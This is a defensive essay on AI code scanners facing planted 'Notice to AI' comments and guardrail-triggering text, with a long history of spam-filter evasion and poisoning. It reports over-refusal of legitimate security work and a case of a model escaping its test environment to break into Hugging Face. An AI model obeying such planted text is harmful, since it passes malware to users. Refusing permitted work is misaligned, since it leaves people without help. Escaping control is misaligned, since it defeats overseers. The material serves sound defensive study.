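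A scanner needs to be asked explicitly whether a page contains planted instructions. When Khodayari and colleagues asked models only to summarise pages with planted instructions, commercial models mentioned the instructions in 25% of cases and small open models in 5%. Asking separately from the main task also helps. In 74% of the cases in *BrowseSafe++* where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had recognised it as an attack in a separate test. A scanner that planted text has misled into reporting a page as clean might therefore still answer correctly if asked whether anyone had tried to influence it.

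Cloudflare researchers tested how planted text affects models that are asked only for a verdict. They added "Notice to AI" comments claiming that the code was safe to 100 malicious or abusive scripts, then asked seven models to judge them, using 18,400 requests. With 20 or fewer comments, one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 comments, another cheaper model detected 91% of the scripts because it treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. One model's detection rate was 14 percentage points higher when the comments were in Russian.

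Cloudflare concludes that a few comments help a script evade detection, but many make it easier to detect. When comments made up less than 1% of a file, the models detected 53% of the scripts on average, compared with 67% without added comments. When comments made up more than 25%, the models detected 99%. But these figures may partly reflect file size, because the same comments make up a larger share of a smaller file, and the models detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes anyway. The changes in each model's detection rate are better evidence, since they come from testing the same scripts with different numbers of comments.

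Cloudflare's study also included no harmless scripts. A model that flags any file full of safety notices would score well on the test, but it would also wrongly flag an honest developer's file that had too many notes to an AI assistant.

The comments in Cloudflare's test made false claims but contained no forbidden subject. Even so, some of the leading models returned garbled answers or refusals when given 1,000 or more of them. Text designed to trigger a guardrail threatens this method more directly, because the defender's question goes into the same prompt as the suspicious file. Claude's guardrail blocked the Shai-Hulud file in Cohen's tests, and it would probably still have done so if the question had been about manipulation instead of malware.

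A trained detector avoids this problem if it returns only a score and has no guardrail in front of it. Liu used two models in a similar way, measuring how likely each was to begin its answer with "Yes" rather than "No". This gives a number even when the model's written answer would have been a refusal. Commercial services don't always expose those probabilities, and an external guardrail could still block the request first. A defender who wants to include such a model can run the pattern rules and the trained detector beforehand and save their results, so that a refusal interrupts only the last check.

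## What a refusal tells the defender

An operator can log a refusal that stops a scanner's last check. Trigger text works only if a guardrail fires, so every successful attack produces a refusal, whether the attacker used an open request for a nuclear weapon, a jumble of unrelated words or a fluent paragraph about a court order. An operator who watches for refusals doesn't have to find the text or know what it looks like. The third premise, that the defender has a route the guardrail can't block, could therefore hold even for text that no detector recognises.

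A false clean verdict produces no such event. If a comment in tidy-dates, the invented package that steals passwords, leads the model to classify the package as a harmless test file, the scanner records it as clean, as it does almost every legitimate package. Fetterman, who studied 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI analysis, reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. When that outcome is a clean verdict, the operator can find the mistake only by rechecking packages that the scanner recorded as clean.

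In a pipeline that fails open, a refusal does not stop the attack, so tidy-dates reaches its victims whether the scanner was deceived or made to refuse. Once someone else exposed the attack, the operator could still use a log of refusals to find which packages had gone through unread. That may be too late for the victims, since in the Hades attack stolen data began arriving within 20 minutes.

### One malicious file, several AI systems

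In June 2026, Cohen gave the same Shai-Hulud file, which opened with weapons text, to several AI systems in the ways people normally use them: through chatbots, through APIs (the interfaces that other software calls), inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer. Claude's guardrail blocked the file in every set-up, and Gemini's blocked it only through the API. The other systems read it to the end.

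Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether a guardrail came before the analysis, not on which model was more capable. The best evidence is Gemini, which found the malware in its chatbot but returned nothing through its API. Automated scanners normally use an API, so an engineer who tested the file in the chatbot would have wrongly concluded that a scanner built on Gemini could read it.

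In the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the malware before the guardrail replaced its answer, and a scanner may be able to save part of that description. Anthropic's example of an API response cut off by a classifier still contains the text written before the interruption, along with the refusal notice. The scanner would have no description to save if the classifier fired before the model began to answer.

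Cohen doesn't give the model versions or the number of runs, and doesn't report testing the same file without the planted text. The rest of the file was malware, which can set off a guardrail by itself. So the tests show that Claude's guardrail blocked this file, but they are weaker evidence that the weapons text was the reason.

The missing comparison may also help explain why Guzmán Lorenzo got the opposite result a few months earlier. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed several kinds of planted text, including weapons text, and continued its analysis. The program around the text was a harmless graph simulation, so little else in the file was likely to trigger a guardrail. The set-up is a less likely explanation, because Guzmán Lorenzo used Claude Code, one of the set-ups in which the guardrail blocked Cohen's file. The results could also differ because of the wording, the model or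 a separate classifier that fired only on Cohen's file.

### Refusals in honest work

Logging refusals is useful only if harmless files seldom cause them. The best evidence on refusals in security work still comes from the student competition that Campbell and colleagues analysed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the students' legitimate requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models never refused requests to analyse logs, but they refused 43.8% of those about making systems more secure, a higher rate than for malware analysis. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

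Models refused students who said they were authorised more often than those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to distrust such statements because people attempting jailbreaks often make false ones. When the researchers rewrote requests to remove the statement, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they describe rewriting requests that models had refused, and a model whose answers vary would probably accept some of those on a second attempt anyway. Requests that combined a statement of authorisation with an attack-related word had a 50% refusal rate, but the published percentages imply that this group contained only about ten conversations.

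The effect matters for AI scanners because their standing instructions usually tell the model that it is doing security work. Campbell and colleagues expect such instructions to make AI agents refuse more often, but they tested only what students typed.

Their refusal rates are probably too high. A program counted refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, including "could be used for", which also occurs in helpful answers. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%.

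Newer models also refuse legitimate security work. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) reports that stronger safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 led it to refuse harmless tasks such as reading security materials and writing defensive code. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes a more serious case from July. An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud-based model refused to help investigate. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run itself, but the refusal delayed its response.

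### How often a refusal would mean an attack

The hypothetical collection of a million packages shows how much refusals not caused by trigger text matter. It contains 1,000 malicious packages, 50 of them with trigger text. Suppose the guardrail refuses all 50, and also refuses 95 of the other 950 because of the malware itself. The table compares two assumed refusal rates for harmless packages.

| | 1 in 10,000 harmless packages refused | 1 in 100 harmless packages refused |
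|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless packages | 100 | 9,990 |
| Refusals of malicious packages with trigger text | 50 | 50 |
| Refusals of other malicious packages | 95 | 95 |
| Share of refused packages that are malicious | 59% | 1.4% |
| Share of refused packages with malicious trigger text | 20% | 0.5% |

At the lower rate, a refusal is good evidence that a package is malicious, though most of the malicious packages refused contain no trigger text. At the higher rate, nearly all refusals are false alarms, but a refused package is still 14 times as likely to be malicious as one chosen at random, so it is worth reviewing. At ten minutes each, the refused packages would take a person about 41 hours to review at the lower rate and about 1,700 hours at the higher one.

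Nobody has published the refusal rate of an AI scanner on ordinary packages, but an operator can measure it, and Bianco advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse. Without a normal rate for comparison, an operator can't tell an attack from a vendor's change to its guardrail. A vendor's change would probably affect many unrelated packages at once.

An operator can learn more by comparing a package with its own earlier versions. A genomics package might trigger a biology classifier for innocent reasons, but its earlier versions probably would have too. If the scanner read the last 20 versions and refuses the new one, something in the latest changes caused the refusal. The operator can then examine only the lines that changed. This would help with attacks such as Hades, which added malware to existing packages, but not with a new package like tidy-dates.

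A refusal's category can also help the defender. Anthropic's API can return one with each refusal, such as "cyber". According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, and Opus 5.5 has separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. As of September 2026, the company's false positive rates were lower for biology than for cybersecurity. A biology refusal would therefore be surprising for a package that formats dates, whereas a cybersecurity refusal could easily come from a legitimate network-testing tool. An attacker who knew this could make the trigger text resemble a request for a cyberattack so that the refusal looked routine.

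### Refusals caused by the code itself

A refusal can also point to a problem that nobody planted. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (October 2026) describes a method the security company calls Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. Its premise is that a guardrail meant to keep a model from helping attackers can reveal issues that defenders can interpret and act on.

A refusal could help a defender find a flaw because a guardrail that blocks help with break-ins is more likely to fire on code that offers a way to break in. A programmer might ask a model to explain two similar functions and get a refusal for only one. That function may contain an exploitable flaw, or just a variable with an alarming name. The programmer can't tell which from the refusal alone, but knows where to look.

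An operator who finds no planted text in a file that a malware scanner refused shouldn't assume the refusal was a mistake.

### Recording the refusal

Cohen advises treating a refusal as a null result, neither a pass nor a failure. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, suggests marking the file "assessment incomplete" and continuing by another route. The software has to recognise a refusal before it can do either.

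Refusals are easier to identify when they have a distinct stop reason, a short code that indicates to the calling program why the model stopped. The agent framework Strands Agents has separate codes for a normal finish, a refusal by a classifier, a guardrail's intervention, filtered content and a full context window. The code for a full context window would also help to detect packages that flood a scanner with text. A program that ignores these codes can still miss a refusal. When a customer submits many requests to Anthropic as a batch, the service lists a refused request as "succeeded", and only the stop reason shows that the model declined.

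Refusals that a model writes itself have no such code. A scanner can catch most of them by requiring every answer to contain exactly one of two verdicts in a fixed format. An apology, an empty answer or a garbled one would fail that check, and the scanner would record that it had no result. A vague answer in the correct format would still get through.

The operator also depends on the vendor to reveal when a guardrail has acted. One of Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 originally made the model less effective at certain AI research requests without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. According to the programmer Simon Willison, it also promised that its API would return a reason for refusing these requests. That safeguard didn't concern malware, but a hidden malware safeguard would leave the operator with a poor analysis and nothing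 unusual in the log.

Trigger text can also cause further refusals for as long as it stays in a conversation. If a scanner checked 50 packages in a single conversation and the third contained trigger text, the scanner could lose the results for the 47 after it and make innocent packages look suspicious. Olejnik recommends isolating each item so that a refusal can't affect the rest of a batch.

### Trying again

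Sending the file back to the same model usually produces another refusal. Anthropic's apps automatically pass many blocked requests to a less capable Claude model, and API customers can turn on the same feature. The second model has its own safeguards, so it may refuse too. If it answers, the operator should keep a record of the first refusal, because a weaker model's judgment that the file is clean is less reassuring when a stronger model was blocked.

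Cohen's results suggest that a model from another company may be a better choice. ESET recommends using several models together with other kinds of analysis, and says no language model should decide alone that code is safe. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting models is its business, but Bianco points out that most organisations lack that expertise and need to prepare a fallback in advance.

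Some operators might prefer a model altered to remove most of its refusals. *Beyond Refusal* compares such models with their unaltered versions and measures separately whether a model gives a usable answer and whether that answer is correct. Security teams should measure both before choosing a fallback, because a model that never refuses but often misses malware would report it as clean, and that error is harder to notice than a refusal.

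An operator can also remove the suspected planted text and ask the same model again. If the scanner refuses tidy-dates with its comments and reads it without them, the comments caused the refusal. This is much stronger evidence of an attack than the refusal alone, since the model would still refuse a legitimate security tool whose working code sets off the guardrail, even without its comments. It doesn't prove malice, because developers who want to keep AI systems away from their code may use similar comments.

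Text hidden among a program's data is harder to remove, but the operator can search for it by submitting part of the file at a time. If a single passage out of 128 causes the refusal, the operator can find it in seven requests by testing half of the remaining passages each time. The search could fail if the guardrail reacts to several passages together. It also takes more work than running the file on an isolated machine, which might reveal the malware anyway.

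### Swamping the reviewers

If refusals trigger human review, an attacker can try to cause more refusals than reviewers can handle. ESET warns of a similar tactic, in which attackers steer AI agents towards actions that need human approval and exploit the delay.

Suppose a team can review 200 packages a day, and an attacker publishes 2,000 harmless packages containing trigger text, along with one malicious package. If the team reviews them in random order, it will take five days on average to reach the malicious one and ten days to finish. Honest developers whose packages also caused refusals would wait in the same queue. A company that releases held packages after a day to avoid complaints would let most of the attacker's packages through unread, very likely including the malicious one.

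The attack also costs the defender money. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before the model has written anything, including those from its biology classifier. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but a scanner's operator would also pay it when an attacker's file triggers the refusal.

Flooding is easy to notice, however. If the 2,000 packages carried the same comment, a reviewer who had seen one could write a rule to group the rest. The attacker could vary the wording, but many new packages from a few accounts would still stand out, as would a sudden rise in refusals. The operator could also run every refused package on an isolated machine and have a person review only those that behaved suspiciously. Most of the harmless packages would pass this test, leaving the malicious one near the front of the queue unless it hid its behaviour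 while being tested.

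## How spammers' disguises became evidence

Once a signature matches an attacker's comment about nuclear weapons, the attacker can misspell the words that trigger the match, surround them with harmless text, or try to make the filter block so much that its owner stops using it. Email spammers had the same options in the early 2000s, and researchers measured how well each one worked.

### A filter that counts words

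The first spam filters used hand-written rules, much like the pattern rules that look for planted text. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes spending about six months on such rules. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of Graham's spam and blocked 1.2% of wanted mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more wanted mail.

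Graham then used a program to count how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and in 4,000 wanted ones. The count included headers and formatting code, which contained evidence that a person would probably have missed. The code for bright red text, "ff0000", was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

From these counts, the program calculated a probability p for each word that a message containing it was spam. When a new message arrived, the program took the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

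P(spam) = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / [p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

This is Bayes' rule with the assumption that spam and wanted mail are equally common. A word with spam probability p contributes odds of p/(1 − p), and the program multiplies the odds for all the words. In Graham's mail, "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, which give odds of about 32 and 99 to 1. With no other evidence, a message containing both would have odds of about 3,200 to 1 of being spam, a probability of 99.97%. Programmers call the method naive Bayes because it treats words as independent.

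Graham considered blocking wanted mail much worse than missing spam, so his program counted every word in wanted mail twice. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) reports that an improved version missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in a month. That version had wrongly blocked 5 of about 7,740 wanted messages in total, although Graham thought this sample was too small to give a reliable rate.

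### Why "V1agra" was worse than "Viagra"

Spammers misspelled words that would identify their messages as spam. The invented example below uses 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones. It adds one to every count so that a word never seen in wanted mail doesn't get an infinite ratio.

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Wanted messages containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viagra | 300 | 6 | 301 / 7 = 43 |
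| V1agra | 200 | 0 | 201 / 1 = 201 |
| A misspelling nobody has used before | 0 | 0 | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| Thursday | 99 | 199 | 100 / 200 = 0.5 |

"V1agra" appears in fewer spam messages than "Viagra" but is much stronger evidence of spam. People sometimes mention the drug in ordinary mail, but they have no reason to spell it with a digit.

A new misspelling helps the spammer at first because the filter treats it as neutral. After it has appeared in 42 spam messages and no wanted ones, its ratio is 43, the same as the correct spelling's, and further spam containing it makes it stronger evidence than the correct spelling.

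The real numbers were even further apart. In Graham's *So Far, So Good* (2003), "Viagra" has a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, or ratios of about 65 and 5,000. Graham notes that the gap would be smaller for most people, because much of his legitimate mail was about spam and often mentioned Viagra.

Other disguises failed in the same way. Some spammers put spaces between the letters of a word, but Graham's filter soon assigned a lone "S" in the subject line a spam probability of 0.94. Others sent the advertisement as a picture, which required formatting code that was rare in the mail Graham wanted. Randomly generated sender names also made spam easier to catch, since none of the strangers who wrote to Graham for legitimate reasons were called Krystal or Louella.

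Unit 42 found a recent version of this trick in planted commands that had invisible characters between their letters. An attacker who misspelled the words in a weapons comment to avoid a phrase rule could give defenders a stronger signal, and the misspelled comment might no longer trigger the guardrail.

### Padding spam with innocent words

Spammers also added words that are more common in wanted mail. In the invented example, a message whose only telling word is "V1agra" has odds of 201 to 1 of being spam. Adding eight words like "Thursday", each with a ratio of one half, divides those odds by 256, to about 0.8 to 1, or a 44% chance of spam. Graham's filter blocked only messages above 90%, so five such words would have been enough to get the message through.

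Real spam was harder to get past Graham's filter because it usually contained many words that strongly suggested spam. The filter used only the 15 strongest words in a message, so if an advertisement had 15 words with ratios of 43 or more, the filter would ignore "Thursday". To affect the result, the spammer needed words that were very typical of the recipient's mail. "Lisp" was such a word for Graham, who wrote about programming, but it would have been neutral for most people.

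Graham warned that a filter using every word would be easy to fool with a large block of added text. John Graham-Cumming's filter, POPFile, used every word and counted each repetition separately. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a test in which the word "one" was added 1,000 times to a drug advertisement that POPFile had correctly identified as spam. The word was nearly neutral, with a spam probability of 0.464, but 1,000 repetitions divided the odds of spam by about 10⁶², and POPFile let the message through.

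The two researchers recommend a simple rule that limits how many times a filter counts the same word. A similar rule would catch the npm package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times.

### How many good words it takes

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how much padding a spammer would need. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which set the weights of all its words together to best separate spam from wanted mail. When both filters blocked 10% of wanted mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. The 10% rate is high, partly because users had labelled some messages wrongly.

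In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which words will help, while in an active attack, the spammer sends test messages to see which ones the filter blocks. The table shows how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Added words | Test messages needed | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | None | Made detection easier | Made detection easier |
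| Words common in ordinary English | None | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | None | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First good words found by testing | 3,083 to 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found by testing | 61,982 to 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

Random words made spam easier to catch because so many spammers were already adding them. The padding had itself become evidence of spam.

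The active attack was much more efficient. The attacker began with one message that the filter blocked and one that it accepted, then changed words one at a time to get two nearly identical messages on opposite sides of the threshold. The attacker could then add each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked message and keep the words that got it through. The more accurate filter was easier to fool this way because it gave a few words very large weights.

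Lowd and Meek considered looking for lists of unrelated words, since a block of them looks odd. But they noted that a spammer could make the padding much less conspicuous by finding ordinary paragraphs that contain the same words, or by using a language model to write sentences around them.

### Training on the padded messages

The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. They added up to 100 good words to each spam message in half of their test collection, retrained the filters on the result, and tested them on the other half. Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam when the messages were padded, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining, both filters caught about as much padded spam as they had caught unpadded spam before the attack.

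The spammer in this test could not search for new words after the filter changed. Lowd and Meek say they are assuming, and hoping, that defenders can retrain filters faster than spammers can find new word lists.

*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) found that retraining a filter could turn padding into evidence of spam. When the researchers added 500 good words to half of the spam in their tests, the share of all spam that a naive Bayes filter caught fell from 98.4% to 50.0%, so nearly all the padded messages must have got through. They then retrained the filter on spam with a few good words added. When they added 30 words to each of those training messages, good words in a new message made the filter more likely to catch it. This worked only because the same words kept turning up, and a spammer with a fresh list would have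 avoided it.

They also built a filter that didn't depend on retraining. It sorted a message's words into spam-like, neutral and innocent groups, evaluated each group separately, and blocked the message if any group looked like spam. Innocent words could no longer cancel out suspicious ones, so the same 500-word attack reduced the share of spam caught only slightly, from 96.3% to 92.7%.

A guardrail that blocks a whole file because of one comment works in a similar way. Harmless code doesn't cancel out a request for weapons in the same file, which is useful when the request is real. But the same design lets a malware author stop an AI scanner by adding a single passage. Spam filters seldom had this problem because a spammer couldn't add suspicious words to someone else's wanted mail.

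### Poisoning the filter

A spammer could, however, influence what the filter learned from. In a poisoning attack, the spammer sends messages designed to distort the filter's word counts once the user or the filter has labelled them. Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that makers of other kinds of filter warned about poisoning, while makers of Bayesian filters dismissed it. Graham-Cumming had an interest too, as the creator of the Bayesian filter POPFile, but reviewed the published tests of both padding and poisoning.

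Adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of the modified messages delivered. Active attacks worked well but required feedback, which a defender could often prevent by blocking the remote images that let a spammer tell when someone has opened a message. In another experiment, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam that a filter was learning from. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

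Graham-Cumming then tried sending a filter up to 100 extra spam messages for every real one. Each extra message contained a single made-up word, such as "HLAHEJGE". These words lowered the spam probability the filter calculated for every other word, and the share of real spam it caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%. The attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 advertisements through. Regularly deleting rare words from the filter's database would have defeated it. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

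A few months later, Guillion and Graham-Cumming found an easier method in their work on POPFile. They sent it three spam messages containing the words "thanks", "next" and "end" 1,000 times each. POPFile let them through, and the user marked them as spam. POPFile then blocked a legitimate email containing those three words. The researchers had chosen the words to match that email, but they point out that a spammer who sent hundreds of messages could use the same words by chance.

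### Making the filter block wanted mail

In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, presented an attack meant mainly to cause false positives. The attack targeted SpamBayes, a popular filter that sorts messages into spam, wanted mail and "unsure". In the paper's scenario, an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail. The attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, and the staff correctly label them as spam. The filter then learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

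The researchers started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total. The emails contained the 90,000 most common words from an archive of online discussions. SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of wanted mail. An attack using a standard English dictionary was less effective because the dictionary lacked the slang and misspellings people use in real messages.

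The attack was meant to make the victim switch off the filter, which would let the attacker's advertisements reach the inbox. Trigger text also makes a protective system treat harmless material as harmful, so that its owner has to manage without it, but it does this one file at a time and needs no access to the training data. In a pipeline that fails open, the attacker doesn't have to wait for someone to switch off the scanner.

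Nelson and colleagues also tested a less noticeable attack, aimed at a single message. For example, a company bidding for a contract could try to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's offer by sending the customer spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and staff. In tests on 20 target messages, an attacker who sent 300 emails and could guess 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

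The dictionary emails stood out for their length. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined. The researchers tested two defences, and neither relied on the emails' length.

The first defense measured the effect of each new message before the filter learned from it. It trained a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, compared the results on 50 others, and repeated this five times with different messages. Every dictionary email made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more wanted messages on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 extra errors. A threshold between these numbers identified every attack email without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

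This defence resembles removing the comments from a refused package and asking the model again, since both methods find harmful text by its effect. But it failed against spam aimed at one future message, because that spam had little effect on the messages used for the check.

The second defence adjusted the scores at which the filter labelled a message spam or unsure. The dictionary emails raised the scores of spam and wanted mail together, so the researchers thought new thresholds might still separate them. Wanted mail no longer went to the spam folder. But even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training messages, the filter marked almost all spam as unsure, and someone would have had to sort those messages by hand.

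### A phishing file full of business jargon

Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a disguise that attackers probably wrote with AI. On 18 August 2025, attackers used a small business's stolen email account to send a file that looked like a PDF but was an SVG, an image format that can contain program code. Opening it took the user to a web page that asked for a security check, and Microsoft thinks a fake login page would have come next.

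The attackers had hidden the program in a long series of words such as "revenue", "operations" and "shares". A script in the file converted the words back into instructions. The file also contained an invisible business chart, so that anyone who glanced at the code might take it for a sales report.

Microsoft's AI assistant, Security Copilot, flagged the code as probably written by a language model because it had long descriptive names with random endings, needlessly elaborate structure, generic comments, formulaic methods of concealment, and technical declarations that the attack didn't need. Microsoft says such features can become new detection signals.

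Microsoft lists five signals that its filter used to stop the emails: the sender and recipient addresses were the same, with the real targets hidden; the file had a suspicious type and name; it led to a domain already linked to phishing; the website tracked its visitors; and the code was scrambled. The disguise was therefore one signal out of five, and it counted because it was a disguise, whoever had written it. The signs of AI authorship came from a later analysis, so they didn't help stop the emails. They would also be weak evidence of an attack by themselves, because honest programmers who use AI assistants produce wordy comments and long names too.

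AI can also remove the oddities that give spam away. Graham thought in 2003 that spammers could probably avoid telltale words only by rewriting their messages in ordinary language, and that software couldn't do this: "It would take AI to do that." Researchers have since used a language model to rewrite spam, and the filter SpamAssassin accepted up to 73.7% of the results. It accepted at most 0.4% when they only replaced words using a dictionary.

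Researchers estimated that AI had written at least half of the spam in a large collection by April 2025. According to Columbia Engineering, whose researchers took part in the work, attackers were mainly using AI to correct typos and grammar, which makes spam harder to detect. The spelling "V1agra" became evidence of spam because it was so unusual, but correct spelling is common in legitimate email too.

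### How guardrails differ from spam filters

Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter, trained on that user's own mail. A spammer couldn't know which words each filter trusted, and would have to send a new test mailing after every change. Graham was less optimistic about filters that were the same for everyone, and by 2003 a company was offering to check customers' mailings against SpamAssassin before they were sent. Lowd and Meek also studied a shared filter, used across Hotmail, and Nelson and colleagues studied one shared by a whole organisation.

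A commercial guardrail usually serves many customers too. An attacker can buy access to the same model and practise on it, although the scanner's own instructions may change the result. The scanner's operator can't retrain the vendor's guardrail after an attack, but can train a separate detector on planted text and on the harmless files the scanner normally checks. If outsiders can't test that detector, it has some of the advantages of Graham's personal filter.

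The operator will have far fewer examples to learn from than Graham had. Suppose a phrase appears in 5 of 4,000 malicious packages and in none of 4,000 harmless ones. With one added to each count, the ratio is only 6. If the operator checked a million harmless packages and still found no matches, the ratio would rise to about 1,500. Collecting harmless files can therefore strengthen the evidence even when attacks are rare.

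Malicious packages are also much rarer than spam. Graham's formula assumes that half of all messages are spam, so a ratio of 201 gives a 99.5% chance that a message is spam. In the hypothetical collection where 1 package in 1,000 is malicious, the same ratio gives only about a 17% chance that a package is malicious.

Spammers also have to write messages that customers can understand and that persuade them to buy something. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, found that this makes it harder to place words added to fool a filter. They trained two small language models, GPT-2 and BERT, as spam filters, then tested them on spam containing added words that had fooled a different kind of filter. All the spam got through when the words were at the start of the message, 27% to 53% when they came after the first sentence,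 and only 1% to 12% when they were at the end.

Readers are also most likely to notice irrelevant words and delete the message when those words come at the beginning. The filters read only the first 32 tokens, so words at the start could push much of the advertisement past that limit. That probably explains part of the perfect score, and a filter that read whole messages might give different results.

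Trigger text doesn't have to persuade a customer, so attackers can make it as long and strange as they like. It can even be meaningless to people, like the short strings Zhang and colleagues found. But it only works if the guardrail detects it, so attackers can't hide it from the guardrail the way spammers hid "Viagra" from filters by writing "V1agra", which people could still read.

Graham was confident in filters because spammers "have to deliver their message". But a malicious package can do its damage without the planted text. In the invented package tidy-dates, the attacker could delete the comment about weapons or replace it with a false description, and the program would still steal passwords.

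## How long spam tricks lasted once filters knew them

Many spammers dropped a trick once filters recognised it, but others kept using tricks that filters had recognised for years. Researchers can measure both with the free filter SpamAssassin, because its rules are public and each release has a date. It has hundreds of rules, each worth a number of points, and labels a message as spam when the total passes a threshold, usually 5. Researchers can run those rules over an archive of old spam to see how often a trick appeared before and after the filter began to detect it.

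### Extinction and coexistence

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) tracked spam tricks over time by applying 495 of SpamAssassin's tests to an archive with an average of 38,889 spam messages a month. They called a trick extinct if its share of spam fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, and coexistent if spammers were still using it steadily at the end. They called it complex if its use fluctuated widely or mixed the two patterns.

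One trick that died out used HTML, the formatting code of web pages, to disguise words from the filter. It spread in 2003 and then slowly declined, which Pu and Webb attributed to better filters. By contrast, spammers kept putting characters in the subject line that email standards don't allow there, even though filters could detect this trick.

Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages from July 2003 to August 2007. Pu and Webb hadn't published their method of sorting tricks into groups, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. They first added up how much each trick's share of spam changed from month to month, and classed those with the largest totals as complex. They gave every other trick a score:

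e = the sum, over all months n, of b(n) / (M − n + 1)²

M is the number of months, and b(n) is 10 points if the trick appeared in 10% to 80% of that month's spam, 5 if it appeared in less, and 1 if it appeared in more. A month without the trick scores −10, or −1,000 if it is the final month. Dividing by the square gives recent months the most weight. A trick is coexistent if its score is above zero and extinct otherwise.

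These definitions are looser than their names suggest. A trick that appeared only in the last two of 50 months, in one message each month, would score 5 + 1.25 − 3.75 = 2.5 and count as coexistent. A trick that never appeared would count as extinct.

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 tests (48%) | 316 tests (51%) |
| Coexistent | 64 tests (13%) | 197 tests (31%) |
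| Complex | 195 tests (39%) | 111 tests (18%) |

Both studies classified about half the tricks as extinct, but their results differ for the rest. Irwin and Friedman suggest that every trick tends towards extinction. Their figures support this only weakly, because their study covered a longer period than the other one yet found a larger share of coexistent tricks. But the difference may come from the sorting method or the data. They used a newer version of SpamAssassin that had kept only 383 of the older version's 795 tests. Their messages came from one personal mail server and a service for about 3,000 school users, and averaged 3,385 a month, so a rare trick could easily be missing from the final month by chance.

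### Old filters and new spam

*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) ran six releases of the SpamAssassin filter, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages sent between 1998 and 2010. The messages came from spam traps, email addresses that exist only to attract spam. The researchers used only the rules that examine a message itself, because they couldn't reconstruct old blacklists of senders.

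Each release's new rules matched less and less spam after the release date. The only exception was the 2009 release, probably because it was too recent to show a decline. The table shows some of the largest changes for individual features.

| Feature of the message | Release | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
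| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| HTML only, with no plain-text version | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name looks like a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Drug names in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Most of the features that disappeared were easy to remove. A spammer can correct a date or stop writing in capitals without changing anything else. But five of the ten most persistent features concerned the name that the sending computer gives when it contacts a mail server. In these years spammers were moving to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and these names were probably a result of using them. To avoid filter rules based on these names, a spammer might have had to give up a useful way of sending spam.

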